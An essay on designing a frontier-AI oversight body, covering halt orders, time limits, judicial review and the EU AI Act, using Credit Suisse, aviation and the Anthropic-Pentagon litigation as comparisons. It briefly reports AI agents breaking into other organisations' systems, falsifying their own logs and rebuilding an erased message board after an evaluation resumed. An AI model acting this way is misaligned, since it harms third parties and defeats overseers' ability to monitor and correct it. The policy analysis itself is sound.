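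The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) intervened at Credit Suisse for more than ten years before the bank collapsed. According to its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), from 2012 onwards FINMA completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal charges. From 2018 to 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews, which produced 382 demands for action. It ordered the bank to hold more capital, restricted parts of its business and made it record the responsibilities of about 600 senior managers. After two scandals in 2021, FINMA told the bank's chair in a letter that it doubted the current managers could run the bank in difficult times. By late 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new, but the bank's weaknesses kept returning.

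FINMA could not fine Credit Suisse, normally could not publish its proceedings, and had no system for holding named managers responsible for their areas. It had little influence over pay because its rules let banks deviate from them if they explained why. Over ten years, Credit Suisse lost a net 2.1 billion Swiss francs and paid more than 33 billion in bonuses and other variable pay.

At the other extreme, FINMA had a restructuring order ready for signature on 19 March 2023. It would have wiped out the shareholders, replaced the chair and raised the bank's capital by about 73 billion francs. The authorities chose the takeover instead. Nobody had restructured a bank of that importance in this way, and if the restructuring had failed, bankruptcy would have been the only option left.

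After the Credit Suisse crisis, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA (2023) concluded that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) blamed the bank's managers and found no official misconduct that had caused the crisis, but it regretted that FINMA never withdrew its recognition that the bank was properly run, as Swiss law requires. The committee also could not understand why FINMA had relaxed the bank's capital requirements in 2017. Without that relief, Credit Suisse would have narrowly missed the requirements in 2021 and missed them by a wide margin in 2022. In its reply, FINMA (2024) pointed to the committee's finding that enforcement proceedings had reached their limits where a bank's leaders were unwilling to cooperate.

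Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that FINMA "never pulled the top rung". That is fair, but it leaves out the reason. FINMA had many ways to criticise and some to restrict, but its next measures were far more severe and might have destroyed the bank it was trying to protect. Braithwaite's example of the television station is similar.

To fill the gap, the Swiss government now proposes fines of up to 10 per cent of a bank's average annual operating income, further penalties for carrying out an order late, and power to intervene before a breach of the law (Mondaq's *Federal Council Launches Consultation On Amendments To Banking Act And Liquidity Ordinance* (2026)). The changes could not take effect before early 2029, almost six years after the collapse (Bluewin's *Federal Council Wants to Tighten the Reins on Bank Executives*). In 2025, FINMA closed 55 proceedings without telling the public,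 because the legal conditions for disclosure were not met or courts prevented it (Bluewin's *FINMA closes significantly more proceedings in 2025* (2026)).

An AI oversight body should be able to impose fines and daily penalties from the start. It also needs its most severe measure to be one it can use without causing chaos. FINMA had approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan, but parts of it proved unworkable in the crisis. The body could require an AI developer to keep an older, safer model ready to replace the current one, and to practise the switch while an outsider watches. The World Internet Conference gives one score for whether arrangements exist for suspending or withdrawing AI systems, and another for whether an authority has taken such measures since 2024.

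The 2017 relief also suggests that a decision to relax a requirement should have written reasons and an end date, just as an order should. The AI body's task is easier than FINMA's in one respect, because a harsh public order can start a run that destroys a shaky bank, but bad news about a model does not make the model more dangerous.

### Limits on what it may order

The charter should list every order the body can give, so that the administrator can't invent a new one during a crisis. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short published list of activities that an outside supervisor could stop: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Vague wording makes it hard to predict when such a power will be used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety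 Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for promising to "pause development when necessary" without stating what would trigger the pause.

A closed list can leave out a measure needed against a new danger. Keeping the list strict for halts but looser for conditions helps, because a mistaken condition does much less damage than a mistaken halt. For conditions, the charter might allow any technical safeguard that addresses the risk that prompted the order.

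She should also have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, and explain why each milder measure she considered would fail. If a filter can block a jailbreak by tomorrow, she may need to switch off one feature tonight, but not the whole model. Effectiveness matters as much as restraint, since otherwise a developer could demand a series of weak remedies before accepting one that works.

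Every order needs an expiry date, because the amount of evidence needed to justify a halt depends on how long the halt lasts. If a halt costs the public the same amount each day and averts the same share of the harm whatever its length, then under the earlier formula a hundred-day halt requires a probability of harm twenty times as high as a five-day halt does. Nobody can work out how much evidence would justify a halt "until further notice".

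The shortest time limit should apply to emergency orders, which take effect before a full hearing and lapse unless someone confirms them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor inside the company impose a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body could extend. Officials may renew a five-day order twenty times, so each renewal should require evidence gathered since the last one. A developer may also try to wait the order out, so time spent withholding records or keeping testers away should not count toward the limit. When an order lapses, a milder measure, such as limiting access to vetted users, can replace it if the administrator has proved enough to justify one.

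Finally, the body should have no power over matters unrelated to safety. After the Fable 5 shutdown, TechCentral reports, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become a tool officials could use "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". To guard against this, each order should name the risk it addresses, and a judge should be able to strike out any part that does not reduce that risk. The administrator could then require a developer to block instructions for making a pathogen, but not to change its prices, its political donations or the opinions its model expresses. Under the same limit, the body should not pass information to tax or immigration officials.

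### How a narrow order becomes a total shutdown

An order that covers only some users stays narrow only if the developer can identify them. Americans also lost access to Fable 5 under an order about foreigners because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time.

A developer ordered to block some of its users cannot safely rely on a rough check if every mistake is an offence. For example, an order might cover 2 per cent of a service's million users, and the check might be right for 95 per cent of the people covered and 95 per cent of everyone else. The developer would then block 19,000 of the 20,000 users it should block, miss 1,000, and wrongly block 49,000 others. If each missed user could bring a criminal penalty, the developer's only safe course would be to switch the service off. A developer may not even see who some of its users are, because many people reach a model through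 another company's product.

Before signing an order, the administrator should therefore ask the developer whether it can apply the order selectively, how soon, and with what error rate. The order can then set an allowed error rate. It may be better to restrict what the model does for everyone, for example by blocking all requests to write attack code, since a developer can usually do that without knowing who is asking. The body can also require developers to build such controls and test them before anyone needs them.

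If selective compliance is impossible, the order will in practice be a withdrawal, and the administrator should treat it as one. She would then have to meet the standard of proof for withdrawing a model and accept the shorter time limit.

### Internal use and training

When only the developer's staff use a model, there are no outside customers to vet and no release to suspend, so the useful measures are to demand information, impose conditions and, if those fail, order a pause. It is harder for the administrator to find out that there is something to act on.

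Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an early warning system for such models, based on the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Developers would send structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass them to specialists who can defend against the threat. Mehta argues that regulators who examine one model at a time will miss risks building up at several companies at once, and wants responses agreed in advance. The plan is untested, but events in 2026 support its premise. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. After a serious incident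 at one developer, the body should be able to order every developer to carry out the same search.

Conditions for internal agents can be specific. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would record the agent's actions, because the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own logs.

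An order to pause training has to specify which activities must stop. If the developer may keep using the half-trained model as an agent, the pause prevents the model from learning more but doesn't limit what it can already do. The order also has to state the conditions for lifting it, and repairing the fault that led to it may not be enough. After OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been misusing and erased their message board, the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. The developer should have to show both that it has repaired the fault and that the behaviour has stopped.

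Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more general rule for when the next step may begin. The developer would publish in advance what it must complete first, such as specified evaluations, a review of serious incidents, and an answer to each known uncertainty or an explicit decision to accept it. It would also publish how long each model took to build and how long it was independently checked. They acknowledge that neither figure measures safety, since a long review can be poor.

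### Published weights and foreign models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the body loses most of its powers over that model. It can still demand information, require the developer to test the model further, order hosting sites to remove copies, and stop the developer from offering the model as a service. But, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, there is no longer a company in which to place a supervisor. The body's remaining options are mostly defensive, such as warning the makers of vulnerable software what the model can do so that they can fix their software.

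Even a modest order can help before a model's weights are published. If the body orders a one-month delay and the developer offers the model through its own service in the meantime, most users still have access and defenders have time to prepare. The delay mainly affects people who need to run the model privately or study its weights. Some developers reject the reasoning behind such delays. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, thinks security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers.

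A national body can bar a foreign company from selling or hosting a model in the body's country, as the European Union's AI Act already allows in some circumstances. It can also forbid local cloud companies to supply the company with computing power. It cannot order the company to stop training abroad, and neither measure keeps a determined person from downloading published weights. Hassabis wants his standards body to cover frontier models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American institution would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

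Rosenbacke and colleagues think a company facing a costly order to stop might restructure or move the work to a country where the rules do not apply. They propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but concede that this would bind only willing developers. A rule that covers every model sold in a large market is harder to escape, because a company that moves will still want to sell there.

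### Does a halt hand the lead to others?

The most serious objection to all these powers is that if one country stops its developers, developers elsewhere will overtake them, perhaps with models built with less care. The danger would be the same or greater, and the country that stopped would have less influence over it.

The risk that oversight lets foreign rivals catch up depends on what the administrator orders. Tests, conditions and demands for information barely slow a developer, and suspending a release delays its income but lets its research continue. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, a two-week pause in training shortens that lead by at most about 8 per cent, while a six-month pause eliminates it.

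It also depends on the kind of harm. In the earlier formula, *r* is the share of the harm that stopping prevents. When a developer's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them prevents nearly all of the damage they would do, whatever a foreign company does next, so *r* is close to 1. When the worry is that criminals will misuse a skill that a rival's model will have in three months, a halt delays the misuse by only three months. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but *r* is lower and the case for a long halt is weaker.

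Going too fast also makes a lead easy to lose. If a developer's security is so poor that a foreign government could steal its model weights, a halt to fix the security protects the lead.

Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose that the stops on training and release take effect only when a set number of developers have signed up, as a treaty takes effect once enough countries have joined. Signing first then puts no developer at a disadvantage, but a few refusals can delay the stops indefinitely. This might suit an agreement about the pace of development, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency, when the administrator needs to stop one particular model.

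An agreement between countries would need penalties. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, the former American communications regulator, has observed that international bodies on money laundering and bank safety worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. For AI, the penalty might be losing access to advanced chips or large markets, though this would affect a country less if it made its own chips and had a large home market.

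A long pause in training may well make things worse if one country imposes it while a careless rival is close behind, and none of these replies fully answers that objection. For such a pause, the charter could require the administrator to publish her estimates of how far ahead the developer is, what its rivals will probably do and how much harm the pause would still prevent, and to justify the pause again each month.

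## Who should review its decisions, and how quickly?

An administrator who must justify continuing a halt each month should answer to someone outside her own staff. Otherwise, a mistaken order can last as long as she believes it is right. The reviewer must be able to see what she knew when she decided, and to change the order while doing so still makes a difference.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer starts from the record, meaning the test results, tips, messages and advice the administrator had when she decided. She should complete the record before her order takes effect or, in an emergency, within about a day afterwards. If her lawyers assemble material three weeks later, after the developer has sued, it may be accurate, but nobody can tell whether it influenced her. She must also explain how the record supports the order, including which trigger occurred and why a milder measure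 would have failed. The 30 days the FDA allows for explaining a clinical hold would be too long here, because the whole Fable 5 shutdown was shorter.

The reviewer should have taken no part in the decision and should not work for anyone who did. The charter has to set a deadline for the review, because a developer gains little from winning after its model is obsolete. It also has to provide a remedy, such as letting the reviewer lift the order, narrow it, or send it back for a new decision.

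The quickest kind of review is internal reconsideration by the body that issued the order. This works well for mistakes nobody wants to defend, such as an order that names the wrong version of a model. US rules on transporting hazardous materials, republished in J. J. Keller's *Petitions for review of emergency orders*, give the agency's own chief safety officer 30 days to answer a company that challenges an emergency order without asking for a formal hearing. But an officer in that position may hesitate to contradict colleagues.

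Specialist appeals go to an outside tribunal whose members know the subject well enough to question witnesses and weigh the evidence afresh. Court review usually comes last. Federal judges are the most independent reviewers available because they hold office for life, but they know the least about AI. They mostly examine how the administrator reached her decision.

### The "arbitrary and capricious" test

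American judges usually ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In plain words, could a reasonable official have made this decision on this record? If so, the judge has to uphold it even if he would have decided differently. The Supreme Court listed the ways to fail in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Applied to an AI oversight body, a halt order would fail if the administrator

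- relied on something the law does not let her consider, such as the developer's politics
- ignored an important part of the problem, such as a filter that would have blocked the jailbreak
- gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

Officials who do too little can also fail the test. In *State Farm*, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court sent the decision back because officials had never considered simply requiring airbags. In 2019 the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found that officials had contrived it. An agency's stated reasons therefore have to be genuine as well as plausible.

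Congress can switch this test off, as it did for the export-control powers that Lutnick used against Fable 5.

### Aviation emergency orders

In American aviation, an official can act at once and still face an outside reviewer within days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, mechanics and airlines need to work. The holder may appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. An appeal normally suspends the FAA's order until the board rules. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately and stays in force during the appeal.

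Before April 2000, the board could not review the declaration of an emergency. Congress then gave the holder 48 hours after receiving the order to petition the board for review, and gave the board five days to rule, according to an NTSB notice in vLex's *Practice and procedures*. Under the same statute, the board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of its filing. Under *49 U.S.C. § 1153*, a company that loses then has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The last column of the table applies these deadlines to Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic used its full 48 hours and filed both its petition and its appeal on 14 June.

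| Step | Deadline | Date for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order takes effect | At once | 12 June |
| Company challenges the emergency | 48 hours after receiving the order | 14 June |
| Board rules on the emergency | 5 days after the petition | 19 June |
| Board rules on the merits | 60 days after the appeal | 13 August |
| Company goes to court | 60 days after the board's final order | 12 October |

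In the deliberately narrow ruling on the emergency, one of the board's administrative law judges decides whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise safety. Under the current rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, the judge must also admit suitable evidence, such as sworn statements, on whether the FAA was right to declare an emergency. If the holder wins this ruling, the order is suspended until the appeal is over, but the FAA can still prove its case. Neither side can appeal the ruling to the full board, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). The merits get a full hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, which typically takes one or two days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

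A separate, early ruling on whether a restriction should stay in place during the appeal would suit AI well. By 19 June a judge could have ruled on whether Fable 5 would endanger people if it went back online while the appeal was heard. Officials would have had to produce some evidence about the jailbreak, and Anthropic could have answered with its comparison of other models. The 60 days allowed for deciding the merits are less suitable, because a frontier model may lose much of its commercial value in two months. Lutnick withdrew his controls on 30 June, six weeks before the board's deadline. Thirty days would be better, if the tribunal has the staff to meet that limit.

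Aviation is a slightly weaker model than this comparison suggests. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a different emergency power, without this five-day review, and halting a widely used AI model is more like grounding a fleet than suspending a pilot. The NTSB is also less independent than it was. President Trump dismissed its vice chair in 2025, and after *Slaughter* its members probably have little legal protection from dismissal. A specialist AI tribunal would have the same problem, which is one reason to keep court review of its decisions.

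A review deadline also needs a consequence if the reviewer misses it. Under *49 USC 20104*, an emergency order against a railway must describe the hazard and how to obtain relief. If a company petitions for review and 30 days pass without a decision, the order ends unless the Transportation Secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues. An AI charter could combine this rule with the automatic expiry of emergency orders, so that a slow review never extends a halt by accident.

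### When the evidence is secret

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon, near restricted airspace used by the US Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Nobody showed Ralls the evidence, and a statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

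Ralls sued anyway. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it could still review the procedure the president had followed. The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, which for Ralls meant notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it. The government could keep its classified evidence secret. The ruling entitled Ralls to a fairer procedure but did not return its wind farms, and the company settled in 2015.

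These rights help a company little if the whole case against it rests on one secret intercepted message. A security-cleared lawyer can partly solve this by reading the secret evidence and challenging it on the company's behalf, without telling the company what it is. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have worked this way. In 2012 another federal appeals court faulted the Treasury for freezing an Oregon charity's assets without considering whether a cleared lawyer or an unclassified summary could have let the charity respond.

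A lawyer with a security clearance who reads that a model can hide code in its own weights may not know whether the claim makes sense, and can't ask the client's engineers. An AI oversight body should therefore also get a few independent technical experts cleared, long before any dispute. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

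### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The district court made that order in a dispute over Anthropic's Claude models. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive defended them in public. On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree.

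On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company, and added, "This decision is final." The four-page memorandum containing the government's entire rationale was dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

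He relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 9 March it sued in the district court in San Francisco over the older statute, section 3252, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In both cases it argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, had given it no chance to respond, had gone beyond what the statute allowed and had acted arbitrarily.

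The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case before her continued, but she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, although it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military procurement during a war.

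On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against it for criticising the Pentagon in public, and had denied it due process. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael repeated his fear in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later. Lin cited *Ralls* and concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had raised their concerns beforehand.

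Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. The Pentagon's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, provided it instead. Lin inferred that officials had written the record to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced.

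The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The wording of the two statutes partly explains why, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, because otherwise the government could label any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked.

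The two courts also disagreed about matters that did not depend on the wording. Lin attributed the punishment to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority in Washington attributed it to the contract dispute. Lin found no emergency that excused the lack of notice, while the majority accepted a hearing afterwards because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Yet five weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai before listing it as a Chinese military company. The courts have therefore not settled how urgent a case must be before officials may skip the *Ralls* steps.

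Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Lin's judgment against the section 3252 designation doesn't stop the Pentagon from using the other designation to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

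The case is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a halt order. The Pentagon was partly acting as a customer, and customers can choose their suppliers. A regulator that stops everyone from using a model would probably have to justify its decision more fully.

Courts may overlook a procedural mistake that made no difference to the outcome, which lawyers call harmless error. Lin refused to, because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects in its petition that the majority in Washington excused the missing steps on the ground that they would not have affected Hegseth's decision. If that reasoning stands, an official who has already made up his mind can safely skip the procedure. An AI charter should instead provide that an order lapses if the administrator has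 not filed her record and reasons on time.

### When the body decides not to act

Developers have the money and motive to challenge a halt, but people who think a model should have been halted are in a much weaker legal position. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for lethal injections. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law, unless the statute limits that choice. In 2004, the Court added that judges can compel an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action.

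If a charter provides only that the administrator "may" halt a dangerous model, a court has nothing to enforce. If the charter requires her to rule in writing within five days of learning that a listed trigger has occurred, a court can make her rule and then check her reasons, though it can't dictate the result. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars because the agency had not based its reasons on the statute.

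A person who sues in federal court must also show a concrete injury. Hugging Face could have done that after the July attack, but someone who fears that next year's model will help terrorists probably could not. A specialist tribunal does not have to follow the courts' rules on injury, so the charter can let more people appeal to it. Sensible candidates are organisations that an AI system has harmed, state attorneys general, and the separate technical panel that advises the administrator. Competitors would also try to use appeals against each other, so each petition should have to name a listed trigger and supply evidence for it. The tribunal can then quickly dismiss petitions that fail to do so.

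None of this works unless refusals are recorded. The NTSB is again a model, this time in its investigative role. When it makes a safety recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply. An AI oversight body could keep a similar public register of every trigger reported to it, listing the decision, the reasons and the name of the official responsible, and withhold dangerous technical details until they are safe to release. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June to such a body, anyone investigating the Hugging Face attack could have looked up who let the evaluation continue and why.

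The tribunal should normally send a bad refusal back to the administrator with a short deadline. If the tribunal halted models itself, developers would face two regulators. An exception seems justified when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. The tribunal should then be able to order a few days' delay, because a later correction would be useless.

### Judges, experts and urgency

Many people doubt that judges should second-guess such decisions. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority questioned whether the court could legally do so (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Thayer, who had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in Washington, agrees with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the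 military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026).

Judges have long disagreed about how much technical expertise they need to review an agency's decisions. When the D.C. Circuit reviewed limits on lead in petrol in 1976, Judge David Bazelon argued that judges without scientific training should not evaluate the science themselves, but should make sure that the agency had exposed its evidence to criticism. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency's reasoning was coherent. Two years later, the Supreme Court barred judges from imposing procedures on agencies that the law did not already require. Designers who prefer Bazelon's approach therefore have to write the procedures into the oversight body's charter.

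Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses this body of law to consider how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. He notes that legislatures and courts already supervise agencies more expert than themselves. A court can check that an agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, even if it can't judge whether the decision was correct. He also warns that too much interference in technical fields would lose the benefit of having experts decide. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, but Lin's case supports the main point. She did not need to be an engineer to notice that Michael's central claim had disappeared within a week.

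The complaint that courts are slow is stronger. Lin's first ruling came 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, which is almost as long as Fable 5 was off the market. Her final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's took 200. An emergency order stays in force during the review, so these delays do not slow it, but they make a court a poor first reviewer for a developer that has done nothing wrong.

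Fast review carries a risk because the reviewer can also be wrong. Suppose an administrator issues 20 emergency orders, four of them mistaken, and a tribunal lifts three of the mistaken orders and one of the 16 sound ones. Suppose also that lifting any order saves the public $200 million. Lifting the three mistaken orders therefore saves $600 million. But if the sound order was halving a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster, lifting it costs $1 billion on average and saves $200 million, a net loss of $800 million. With these invented numbers, the tribunal leaves the public $200 million worse off on average, even though it decided 18 of the 20 cases correctly.

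The example leaves out the mistaken orders that an administrator never issues because she knows she will have to defend them. It still suggests limiting the first review to a narrow question, such as whether the listed trigger occurred, because a tribunal is less likely to get that wrong than a fresh estimate of the risk. The tribunal should also be able to replace a halt with a milder measure, which would reduce the harm from a mistake in either direction. It can then examine the risk at the full hearing, with more time and better evidence, and a court can check afterwards that both the tribunal and the administrator followed the law.

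## How far do existing laws and bills answer these questions?

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other AI law to creating an oversight body for frontier models. American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and neither Congress nor Britain has passed a law on frontier models. Chinese officials decide which AI services may reach the public, but they look mainly at the content those services produce.

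### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office.

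A case can begin with a formal alert from the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, which consists of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office an alert, with facts and reasons, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This is a sensible trigger for a review. But the Commission "may" then use its powers, so it can also ignore the alert, and the article doesn't require it to explain why.

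Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information if it states its purpose and sets a deadline. Article 92 lets it test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, when the answers are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out what such tests involve. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would track the testers, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train for them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic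 would have raised an obvious question about its independence under that rule. METR has similar access at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may ask for steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, which is more drastic, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law generally forbids officials to go further than they need to, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, but neither developers nor officials can tell from the text how much.

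The Commission itself also can't switch a model off. If a developer refuses a recall, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would risk €1.2 billion, and if withdrawing its best model would cost more than that, it might prefer to pay. Daily penalties would solve this. The article mentions "periodic penalty payments" in passing, but the only penalty it clearly creates is the fine.

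The July regulation adds an emergency power. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that a developer has broken the Act, and if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This is the closest thing in Western AI law to an emergency order, but it has three problems.

- The order has no expiry date. In competition cases, where the Commission has a similar power, EU law makes it set a fixed period and justify any renewal.
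- It depends on an infringement. If a developer has followed every rule and its model turns out to be dangerous anyway, the Commission can't use this power.
- Its legal basis is open to dispute. The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures for general-purpose models, and the Commission may not use an implementing regulation to add to the law it implements.

Developers would probably raise the last point in the first case, and no court has considered it yet.

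### European hearings and courts

*Article 94*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives developers the procedural rights that a 2019 regulation gives to companies selling ordinary products. An authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order. In an emergency it may issue the order first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

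If Lutnick's letter of Friday 12 June had been a European order with ordinary notice, Anthropic would have had until 26 June to reply, with Fable 5 still available. Under the emergency procedure, the model would have become unavailable at once, as it did in reality, and the Commission would have reviewed its own decision promptly, however that term is interpreted.

Developers have more detailed rights when the Commission plans a fine. It must send them its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and give them access to its file. Developers receive edited versions of the documents, but outside lawyers and technical experts they name can usually read the originals if they agree not to share them. Including technical experts addresses the problem that a lawyer allowed to read confidential evidence may be unable to tell whether it makes technical sense.

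These rights begin only with the preliminary findings that precede a fine. A developer whose model the Commission has taken off the market may therefore see less of the evidence than one facing a fine for sending documents late.

The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can annul all or part of a recall, but can't replace it with a milder measure. A developer has two months to sue, and a full case usually takes well over a year. Judges can suspend an order much sooner, sometimes within days, but the developer must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue normally doesn't count. So the EU has independent review, but nothing like the five-day ruling that a grounded American pilot can get.

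Someone who thinks the Commission should have acted is in a worse position, because the articles on alerts and recalls allow it to act but do not require it to. However, if a company that builds products on another company's model complains and the Commission opens proceedings as a result, the regulation requires the Commission to hear the complainant's views before closing the proceedings.

### How the Commission has used its powers

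The Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It nevertheless used one of those powers within a month of receiving them, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

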